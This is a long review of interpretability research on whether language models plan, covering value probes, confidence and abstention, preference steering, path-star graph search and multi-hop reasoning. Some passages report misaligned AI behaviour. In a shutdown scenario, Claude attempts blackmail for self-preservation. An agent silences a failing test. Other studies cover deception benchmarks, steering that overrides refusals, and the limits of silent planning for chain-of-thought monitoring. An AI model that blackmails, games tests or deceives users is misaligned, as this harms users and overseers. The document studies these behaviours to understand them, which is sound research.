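To find value neurons, researchers trained a small network to predict value (how well an answer will turn out) from a model's activations, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The network remained accurate with less than 1% of its inputs. Predictions made before the answer began had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models on maths and science questions, compared with 0.62 for predictions based on question length. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both sets of questions.

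To study dopamine neurons, the researchers generated several continuations from each paragraph break in a solution and used the share that ended correctly as the value at that point. They kept only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. In two examples, one neuron's activity peaked at important steps in a successful solution and dipped at the error in a failed one.

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, this cut the model's maths accuracy from 75.2% to 20.3%, while removing random neurons hardly mattered. They also tested factual recall in one of the layers, and it fell much less. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should also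 still be able to do the maths, but removing the neurons in one layer left accuracy at 1.2%, so the intervention probably destroyed something needed to solve the problems.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect value-like information. For an ideal agent in one form of reinforcement learning,

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $Q^*$ is the value of taking that action, and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. A token's probability would then reflect how good its consequences are. Language models only approximate such an agent, though, and even a perfect one could have learned the probabilities directly, like a chess network whose training data already contains the results of search.

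### Deciding whether to answer

A model may refuse or hedge because it predicts failure or harm, or because it has learned to do so by association. If "I don't know" often follows questions about obscure people in its training data, it can reproduce the pattern without estimating its chance of being right. In the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, questions that drew "I don't know" had the lowest scores, below those of other failures. The researchers did not change the activations, so this correlation is consistent with both explanations.

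Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested the association explanation more directly. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions with four options each. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, calibrated against its accuracy. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as any other factor they measured, including the question's difficulty and features of its wording. GPT-4o therefore seems unlikely to abstain simply because it associates certain kinds of question with abstaining.

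They then steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector for confidence. Pushing towards low confidence produced abstention on 66.5% of questions, and pushing towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. The questions stayed the same, so their wording can't explain the change. But the researchers made the vector by contrasting questions with a high or low margin

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\ldots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

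where $C_i$ is the confidence in option $i$. The vector may thus partly represent "choose a real answer" instead of "this answer is likely to be right". Their analysis attributes 67.1% of the effect to confidence moving from abstention to the real options. That has the same weakness, because Gemma gives its most probable option, so taking probability away from abstention is nearly the same as making it abstain less.

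When the researchers told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, both that level and the models' earlier confidence strongly affected whether they abstained. This makes abstention look less like a fixed response to uncertainty. But the original instruction had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a suitable one.

A follow-up by Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that the internal signal is only partly a prediction of success. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and only later learned that they could withhold the answer from a user. In four models that did not reason in writing first, stated confidence predicted whether the model withheld its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median difference of 0.13 in AUROC. For confidence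 based on token probabilities, the difference was only 0.018. In Gemma, activations just after the answer already predicted the decision to withhold it, along a direction almost unrelated to correctness. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

These interventions are good evidence that models react to an internal state related to confidence. They come close to showing that the model chooses between two sentences, its answer and a statement that it doesn't know. But the model could do this just by comparing the strength of one answer with a threshold, without working out what would follow from either reply.

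### Unspoken assessments in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains examples of assessments of things other than correctness, which the researchers read with the Jacobian lens while Claude processed a prompt. In one, a user says they took Tylenol and "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the lens showed "safe" and "safely" if the dose was 1,000 mg, but "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

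The researchers found a similar difference in nine prompts that mention a bereavement while asking for practical help. The post-trained model represented words of sympathy prominently before the user's message had ended, whereas the base model tended to represent them only once the reply began. Post-training seems to make the assistant's reaction start earlier. However, "dangerous" describes the dose, not the result of a possible reply, and the model could have learned to associate large doses with warnings.

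A model can also form an assessment that does not control what it writes. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two states of the world, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then began its answer with the option it normally rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for the normally rejected option in 88% of cases. This resembles the chess puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead supported a move that the network did not choose.

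Gurnee and colleagues found an assessment that affected behaviour in a test where an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words that mark the situation as artificial, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

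So the model's assessment that the scene was staged helped prevent blackmail. But that assessment was about the present situation, and the model reasoned in writing before it acted, so the effect may not have stayed within a forward pass. To test whether the model weighed consequences, researchers would have to change its representation of what would follow from blackmail or from doing nothing.

### Counterfactual reflection training

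If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, training it to say something in one situation could affect its behaviour even when it doesn't say anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with counterfactual reflection training, which teaches a model what to say if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect.

The researchers started with ten thousand tasks, let the model work on each, and cut the transcript off at a random turn. In one transcript, the model had just disabled part of a program to silence a failing test. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The original model was shown twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, and wrote a reflection in response to the question. The researchers then trained the model to write the same reflection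 given only the transcript and the question. They calculated the training error only on the reflection, so the model got no direct training in how to continue the task.

The researchers evaluated the model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. The first has 27 transcripts in which an agent fails to find a software bug, plants one, and must then summarise its progress. The second has 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk. A language model graded the replies from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (clear deception). The researchers also removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, 176 for the first benchmark and 63 for the second.

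| Benchmark | Original model | Trained model | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, the removal undid most of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged. This is strong evidence that the new representations made the trained model more honest. On the hidden instructions, the removal made both models more deceptive and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement there must have come from something else.

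The experiment shows that representations of ethical concepts can change a reply even when the model never writes them down, but not that the model predicts the effects of a lie. The reflections paraphrase principles, and an active representation of "honest" could make an admission more likely by association alone.

### Choosing between options

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks. From these choices they calculated each task's utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it, and trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

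The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. In Gemma, the probe normally scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but this ranking reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. The ranking did not reverse for a probe trained on a separate model's text embeddings, so the signal seems to involve more than a task's content.

To test whether the probe's direction affects which task Gemma chooses, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Across the range of strengths they tried, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

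This meets much of the test for claim 4, because the tasks stayed the same while the model's evaluation of them changed. But the evaluation may not be a prediction, since the model may have learned that harmful requests are bad without representing what would happen if it carried one out. Gilg and colleagues report that the same direction can override refusals, which fits this explanation. Both tasks were also in the prompt, whereas a model choosing its next sentence would have to produce the candidates itself.

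Xu and colleagues used an outside program to compare possible continuations by their predicted results. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, and the program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the candidates. The activations therefore held information useful for choosing a continuation, but the model had to write out the candidates before the program could compare them.

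## Finding a path through a graph

A model that plans has to choose its first word before writing the rest, whereas a program can compare continuations that a model has already written. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle in which the first word of the answer depends on all the others.

The puzzle uses a path-star graph, which has a central node and several arms of equal length that never meet. The model reads a list of connections in random order, followed by the number of the central node and the number at the end of one arm. It must then write the path between them. Suppose the centre is 7 and there are three arms:

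- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3 → 88
- 7 → 55 → 21 → 9 → 64
- 7 → 31 → 18 → 76 → 2

The model is given the connections "21 9, 7 31, 40 3, 7 55, 18 76, 9 64, 7 12, 3 88, 55 21, 31 18, 12 40, 76 2" and has to find the path from 7 to 64. The first step could be to 12, 31 or 55, and the connections near 7 don't show which one leads to 64. A guess is right one time in three, or one time in $d$ if $d$ arms lead out from 7. Only the first step is hard, because 55 has just one connection leading outwards, to 21, and the same is true of every later node before 64.

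The puzzle stops being hard if the model works back from 64. Only 9 leads to 64, only 21 leads to 9, and only 55 leads to 21, so three lookups give the first step. The model could also follow all three arms outwards and pick the one that ends at 64. That would be look-ahead in the sense of claim 4, because the model would choose between first steps by where they lead. Working back from 64 involves no such comparison, so it supports claim 3 at most. A model that solves the puzzle must have worked out the route before writing it, but its answer doesn't show which method it used.

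### How teacher forcing hides the hard step

With teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct earlier numbers, so the example above becomes four separate exercises:

| Path so far | Number to predict |
|---|---|
| 7 | 55 |
| 7, 55 | 21 |
| 7, 55, 21 | 9 |
| 7, 55, 21, 9 | 64 |

The model can predict the last three with a shortcut. Given the correct previous number, such as 55, it only has to find the pair that begins with 55 and copy the other number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

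Transformers learn this kind of copying easily. Once they have, their error on the last three exercises is close to zero, and they learn nothing more from those exercises. Without the shortcut, the model could have learned from them to trace the arm, because 9 and 21 are the intermediate results it needs to get from 64 to 55.

Only the hard step is then left to learn. Suppose the solution takes $l$ operations in a row, and the network could use any of $|C|$ operations at each stage. Only one of the $|C|^l$ combinations is correct, which is one in a thousand for ten operations and three stages. A combination with two correct operations and one wrong one still ends at an arbitrary node, so it does no better than one with none correct. Training works by small improvements, and partly correct combinations don't provide any. The argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note an exception.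 If a network tends to repeat the same operation at every stage, training has to find only one operation, which makes the search much shorter.

A model that learns only the shortcut can still score well on the usual measure. In the three-arm example, it would predict 83% of the numbers correctly under teacher forcing, because it always gets three of the four right and guesses the other. But it would find the right path only a third of the time.

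### What Bachmann and Nagarajan found

Researchers trained three models on 200,000 graphs of a given shape: a small GPT-style transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They then tested each model on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three did about as well as guessing.

To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers wrote a randomly chosen first step for them. The models followed the chosen arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 arms, which were hard to learn at all.

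This is a different problem from the better-known one of accumulating errors. If a model gets each token wrong 1% of the time, it has only about a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a mistake. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) includes accumulating errors in its account of the failure. But the models make only one mistake, choosing the wrong arm at the start, and then follow that arm correctly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the small transformer the correct first step, it completed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any loss of accuracy.

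The researchers also tried three changes to the training. In teacherless training, they replaced the correct earlier numbers with dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. In reversed training, the model wrote the path from the goal back to the centre. Finally, they trained a model to predict only the first step. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with path lengths that count both ends:

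| Graph | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 50.4% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 18.9% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 10.4% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 4.5% |

The reversed task is easy because it never requires a choice, but someone has to know in advance that the problem is simpler when worked backward from the goal. Teacherless training doesn't require that knowledge. GPT-2 Large learned the numbers closest to the goal first, which suggests that it learned to work backward on its own. However, teacherless training worked only for some graphs; the small transformer learned just the simplest one, and Mamba learned none.

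The last column helps explain the failure. A model trained only on the first step never sees the later numbers, so it can't learn the shortcut, yet it still does no better than guessing. Avoiding the shortcut is therefore not enough. The model needs the later numbers as hints for choosing the first step, but under teacher forcing it can predict them with the shortcut and not learn to use those hints.

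Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause the same problem. In a novel, a friend turns on the hero, and a later chapter explains that he was a double agent. The novelist had to think of the explanation before writing the betrayal. A model in training sees the betrayal when it predicts the explanation, so it may learn to explain twists without learning to prepare them. Bachmann and Nagarajan haven't tested this idea, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. The failure is probably not total, since Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14B Qwen-3 model usually chooses "an" when the coming noun needs it. But that model has also had instruction tuning, and it only has to anticipate the word right after the article.

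### The case against blaming next-token prediction

Some later researchers accept that models learn the shortcut but dispute what follows from it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how the task came to serve as a counterexample to the view that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task, and notes that the teacherless method didn't work consistently.

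Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reports several ways to make the task learnable for decoder-only models, which write from left to right. He attributes the failure to excess supervision, because the extra targets along the arm make the shortcut possible. He also argues that the task is hard because it contains only one decision, so a model can't start by learning easier parts of it. If he is right, a richer problem could be easier to learn, and the failure is weaker evidence about stories than Bachmann and Nagarajan suppose.

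Another remedy is multi-token prediction, in which the model has to predict several coming tokens from each position during training. It can't predict the later ones by copying, because it hasn't seen the tokens in between. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares this with ordinary training in two-layer transformers and describes a mechanism that works backwards from the goal. These small models were tested on graphs with two arms and three nodes per path, where the only node to find is directly before the goal, so one lookup is enough and hardly counts as planning. The researchers also report the same attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms and five nodes per path, which is more persuasive.

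### Learning to search from easier graphs

A model may also learn the hard cases if its training includes easy ones. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on more varied graphs, in which arrows never lead back to an earlier node. Each model had to name the next node on a path from a given start to a given goal. It saw no part of the answer, so it couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat.

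How well the transformer learned to search depended heavily on its training graphs. In randomly drawn graphs, the model rarely needs to search more than one or two steps ahead to find the goal, and a transformer trained on them did poorly when it had to search further. The researchers then built a balanced set in which every distance up to 20 steps was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. Another, trained on distances up to 12, also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

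The researchers studied how the model searches by changing individual attention weights and parts of the input and tracing which ones affected the answer. The model seems to search from every node at once. Each node's activation holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, the next layer records that node 1 can reach node 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, so in principle six layers could cover 64 steps.

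Even so, training became less reliable as the graphs grew. For models with eight layers and a narrow residual stream of 16 numbers per position, the chance of learning the task fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Making the models bigger didn't help on graphs of 31 nodes. Letting them write out the search made the task easier, but they still did poorly as the graphs grew. The researchers conclude that scale alone won't produce robust search, though all their models were tiny and they say much larger ones might behave differently.

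Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer an explanation for why the mix of examples matters. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine which nodes are connected in graphs up to $3^L$ steps across. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards the correct algorithm, while training on wider graphs pushes it towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has. When the researchers removed the wider graphs from the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

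Hard examples can therefore be harmful, not just unhelpful. But these limits are far above the sizes at which path-star training fails, since three layers already give $3^3 = 27$ steps. The networks in the path-star experiments almost certainly had enough layers to carry out the search, but they failed to learn it.

### How many silent steps models discover

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far models can get without easy examples. They showed each model only path-star graphs of a single size and trained it to give only the first step. They describe a graph by its depth, the number of nodes in each arm beyond the centre, so the example with 7 and 64 has a depth of four. Because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer arms, they convert accuracy into a skill score,

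$$\mathrm{Skill} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $k$ is the number of arms. A score of 0 means the model is guessing and 1 means it is always right. They count a model as succeeding at a given depth if it is clearly better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

| Model | Training on the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | From scratch | 3 |
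| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt only | 7 |

The small transformer succeeds at depth three but fails at depth four. This agrees with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, because the shortest arms in their results have a depth of four. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present the success at depth three as a correction to the earlier results. Using up to 32 layers instead of eight didn't help the small transformer.

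GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, ran with its written reasoning switched off. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for it, and it might reach a greater depth with training. Seven is a generous figure, because a model only has to do detectably better than guessing. But comparing models only by their greatest depth misses much of the improvement between them. At depth six, with examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's skill was about zero for every number of arms, while GPT-5.4 scored between 0.36 and 0.76.

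The limit for the fine-tuned models is less sharp than it looks in the table. At depth five, Qwen3-32B solved graphs with four or five arms almost perfectly but was guessing on graphs with two or three. GPT-4o failed with four arms but succeeded with two, three, five and ten. Difficulty can't explain these gaps, so whether a model finds the method seems to depend partly on luck in training. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples per graph size. More might have helped, although the open models failed at the next depth with 2,000 or 10,000.

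### Finding a method and carrying it out

Fine-tuned models trained at depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Yet the best models trained at depth five beat guessing at depths of up to eight without further training. The models must have been able to carry out the longer searches at least some of the time, but they couldn't learn the method from examples that gave no credit for getting part of it right.

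Two further experiments support this. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards before answering, and the models solved graphs with a depth of 20 after only 20 training updates. The researchers then gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training. It still learned to solve two-arm graphs perfectly up to a depth of six, twice the depth it had reached unaided. The method worked less well on graphs with more arms.

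Saparov and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Searching one step further means repeating the same operation once more, so a model that has learned to search two steps needs only a small change to search three. Training on problems of every distance rewards each of these changes, whereas training only on six-step problems rewards nothing until all six steps work. Ordinary text also contains problems of many sizes, so it may teach models to plan further than path-star graphs of one size would. But GPT-5.4 also learned from a great variety of text, and its performance was still well short of perfect by depth six.

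Some evidence suggests that the models work backwards from the goal to the centre. In the small transformer, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the attention to the graph went to the connections between the goal and the centre. With three or more arms, this share was well above $1/k$ when the model had solved the task and close to $1/k$ when it hadn't. The attention also moved from the goal towards the centre through the layers. The larger models' errors are consistent with this method. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B arms that were too long for it, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm, so it appears to have started from the goal and stopped before reaching the centre.

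These models seem to solve the task by working backwards along a single arm, so they plan without comparing alternatives. Graphs with two arms may be an exception, because there the model could follow one arm and switch to the other if it doesn't reach the goal. Attention patterns on those graphs couldn't distinguish this method from working backwards. They also show only where information could have come from, and Xu and colleagues didn't intervene on the attention to test whether the answer depended on it.

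### Routes the model doesn't take

To compare routes, a model would have to represent more than one. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tested whether models do this on graphs with two correct routes and a decoy. The researchers trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with either two nodes in between (short routes) or four (long routes).

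A second network compressed into one short code everything that the first network computed while reading the graph, except in the last layer. The researchers made a similar code for something later, such as the last-layer activation that determines a future token, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated the mutual information,

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

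where $p(a,b)$ is how often codes $a$ and $b$ occur together. It is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other.

The planning horizon, the researchers' term for how far ahead the early activations remain informative, was longer for routes than for text from a formal grammar. In the grammar text, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On short routes, the activations held more information about the second of the two nodes than about the first, as one would expect if the network works back from the goal.

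For graphs that a network had solved, the researchers measured how much information its early activations contained about the correct route it hadn't written, and divided this by the amount they contained about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the activations contained more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
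|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the unused route leaves a trace, though a much weaker one on long routes. The correct routes share no nodes with the decoy, so simple overlap can't explain the trace. The researchers call this branch awareness and connect it with planners that consider several possible futures and compare them before choosing.

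The result doesn't go that far. A network that works back from the goal would find both correct routes, because both lead there, and would be less likely to trace the decoy. The unused route could then be a by-product of the search. The two routes are also equally correct, so where they lead gives no basis for choosing between them. A better test would make one route worse, for example by adding a penalty near its end, and check whether changing the network's representation of that penalty changes its first step. This would resemble Cruz's experiment on chess puzzles with two competing moves.

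The researchers say that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within the same experiment. They chose it partly because a trained probe can add its own inferences, but the compressing network also affects the result, since it determines which details are kept. Hanna and Ameisen's warning about probes applies to mutual information too, because a network may hold information that it doesn't use.

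The researchers found no consistent difference between ordinary training and multi-token prediction. Multi-token prediction raised accuracy considerably on long routes but lowered it slightly on short ones, and the planning horizons were similar. It may help mainly on tasks like the path-star, where ordinary training gives a model no usable hint about its first decision.

### Would reinforcement learning add pressure to plan?

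A path-star graph can illustrate Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that reinforcement learning might encourage planning. Suppose the model writes the whole path itself and receives a reward only if it arrives at 64. If it begins with 12, nobody corrects it, and it goes on to 88 and receives nothing. A bad first step now loses the entire reward, whereas under teacher forcing it is an error on one token out of four.

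Reinforcement learning would change the incentive without making the method easier to find. The model would learn only whether its path was right, which is less information than the correct first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models saw that step in every training example and still couldn't learn to predict it. A model that guesses would earn the reward one time in three, and a model that got two of the three lookups right would earn it no more often. Rewards would probably help more if the graphs started small and grew, but ordinary training also works better that way.

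The pressure might also teach a model to plan in writing, and probably would if the model were rewarded for correct answers and free to write before giving them. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it usually lets a model write out its reasoning, which makes silent planning difficult to enforce. Their own models learned to plan in writing within 20 updates, at a depth they never came close to reaching silently. Xu and colleagues see the limits on silent planning as good news for people who monitor models by reading their chains of thought, if those limits also hold for other kinds of reasoning.

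None of these experiments compares reinforcement learning with next-token training on the same model and task. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same graphs, one with each method, forbid both from writing anything before the path, and compare the depths they reach.

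## Questions that need several silent steps

The path-star models mostly failed because they never discovered a method. But even a network that has learned a method needs enough layers to carry it out. A transformer with $L$ layers runs through all $L$ and then has to produce a token, whether the prompt asks for the capital of Texas or the answer to a riddle. A common objection to the idea that models reason silently is that hard problems take more steps than easy ones, so a system that spends constant time on each token can't be reasoning in any principled way.

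*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), a position paper, also concludes that language models can't plan by themselves. It proposes having a model suggest plans and a separate program, with guarantees of correctness, check them.

The objection is right about one class of problems. Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, and there is no way to do them in parallel. If a layer can complete at most $c$ steps, a single pass can solve the problem only when

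$$n \le cL$$

Neither training nor a longer prompt can remove this limit. A longer prompt adds computation because attention covers more positions, but the number of layers stays the same.

Many problems are unaffected by this limit. Some need only a few steps, and others look sequential but can be solved in parallel, like the graph search in which the distance covered can double with each layer. Leela spends the same time on every chess position, but its choice can still depend on moves several turns ahead. The limit also applies only to a single pass, and a model that writes out its intermediate results gets another pass for every token.

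Claim 4 wouldn't require a long chain either. To compare two replies, a model would have to represent each one, predict the reaction to it and judge that reaction. It could process both replies in parallel. We therefore can't tell from the fixed number of layers whether models do this. We also need to know how many dependent steps they can complete in practice, which researchers often measure with questions that chain facts together.

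### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the middle answer, Lennon, the bridge entity. The prompt doesn't name him, so if the model reaches "Yoko Ono" by first identifying Lennon, that step is latent. But the model might have learned a direct association between the song and Ono.

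In an early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues examined the two hops separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they tested whether the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder was stronger when the prompt described him than when it described someone else. For the second, they tested whether stronger recall of Wonder helped the model use its stored information about his mother.

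"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" tested prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which a model can complete by identifying the singer and then recalling his mother. For some types of relation, the paper found this two-step pathway in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

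In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families work through two-hop questions across their layers. They built 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tried to exclude those a model could answer by a shortcut. They dropped this question, for example, for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) and the final answer in the activations.

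In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the average results suggest this sequence for the Lennon question:

1. Around layer 8, "John Lennon" becomes readable at the word "Imagine".
2. Around layer 15, information about him reaches "is", the last word of the prompt.
3. Around layer 17, "Yoko Ono" becomes readable at "is".
4. Around layers 32 and 33, the outputs of attention and the MLPs begin to favour the first token of the answer.

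The averages come from 554 questions that the model answered correctly. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 49% of them and the final answer in 71%. Where it didn't find the bridge entity, either the tool missed it or the model used a shortcut that the filter didn't catch. To test the second step, the researchers also blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" across seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

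The order is less consistent within a single position. In three of the six models, the answer became readable at "is" in an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, the averages were layer 31 for the answer and layer 35 for the bridge entity. The final position may be able to use information from "Imagine" without representing Lennon's name, and the two averages also cover different sets of questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats the idea that one hop follows another through the layers as a hypothesis to test.

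### When the middle answer comes too late

The layers of a network don't all hold the same knowledge. If the layers that can retrieve Lennon's wife all come before the layer where "Lennon" appears, the network can't complete the second hop, because information can't travel back to an earlier layer within a forward pass. Biran and colleagues suspected that this is why a model may know both facts and still fail to combine them.

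They collected between 202 and 595 such failures for each model. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable around layer 12 in the failures and around layer 9 in the successes, as their explanation predicts. Four of the six models showed such a delay, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

They tested the explanation more directly with back-patching. They ran a question the model had got wrong, saved the activation at one position in a later layer, and ran the question again with that activation inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets layers that have already run process the later layer's result. The method doesn't require knowing the bridge entity, because the activation comes from the model's own attempt at the question.

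Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. In LLaMA 3 8B, it repaired 39% at the end of the first hop and 47% at the last word of the prompt. In some of these failures, therefore, the network had the facts but couldn't use them in the required order.

These rates show how many failures at least one back-patch can repair, not how much a usable method would gain. The researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a network with 40 layers has 780 possible pairs. With that many attempts, even a disturbance unrelated to the bridge entity might sometimes produce the right answer. A useful control would insert activations from other questions at the same layers and count how often that produces the right answer. The researchers also report that back-patching preserved every correct answer,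 but this means little because each question needed only one pair of layers that did no harm.

### Facts learned separately

Questions about famous people leave some doubt even after filtering, because the training data may have linked the first and last entities in ways the filter can't detect. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this by teaching models invented facts. A model might learn that one fictional person is married to another and, separately, that the second was born in a certain city. If it can then name the birthplace of the first person's spouse without writing anything beforehand, it must have combined the two facts, because no training text stated the answer.

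The researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o in this way. The models couldn't silently combine two invented facts, although they did well when they could write out the middle answer. They could silently combine an invented fact with one they already knew. This is strong evidence of real two-step reasoning, since the models could not have memorised an answer that depended on an invented fact.

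A lack of layers can't be the only reason the networks fail with two invented facts, because the same networks can complete two hops when one fact is familiar. One possible explanation is that pretraining presents a well-known fact in many contexts and so makes it retrievable at several depths, while fine-tuning makes a new fact retrievable only in certain layers. Two new facts might then be available at the same depth, with no later layer able to supply the second. This explanation would extend the "too late" account, but the result doesn't establish it.

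### Swapping the spider for an ant

Back-patching moves an entire activation, so it doesn't show which part supplied the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more targeted test with the Jacobian lens. The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every position changed the answer to "6".

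They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap made the model's top choice the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the direction for "8", in which case swapping the animals would change the answer without a second step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the animals worked about 17% earlier in the network. If the "spider" direction had acted only through a hidden "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

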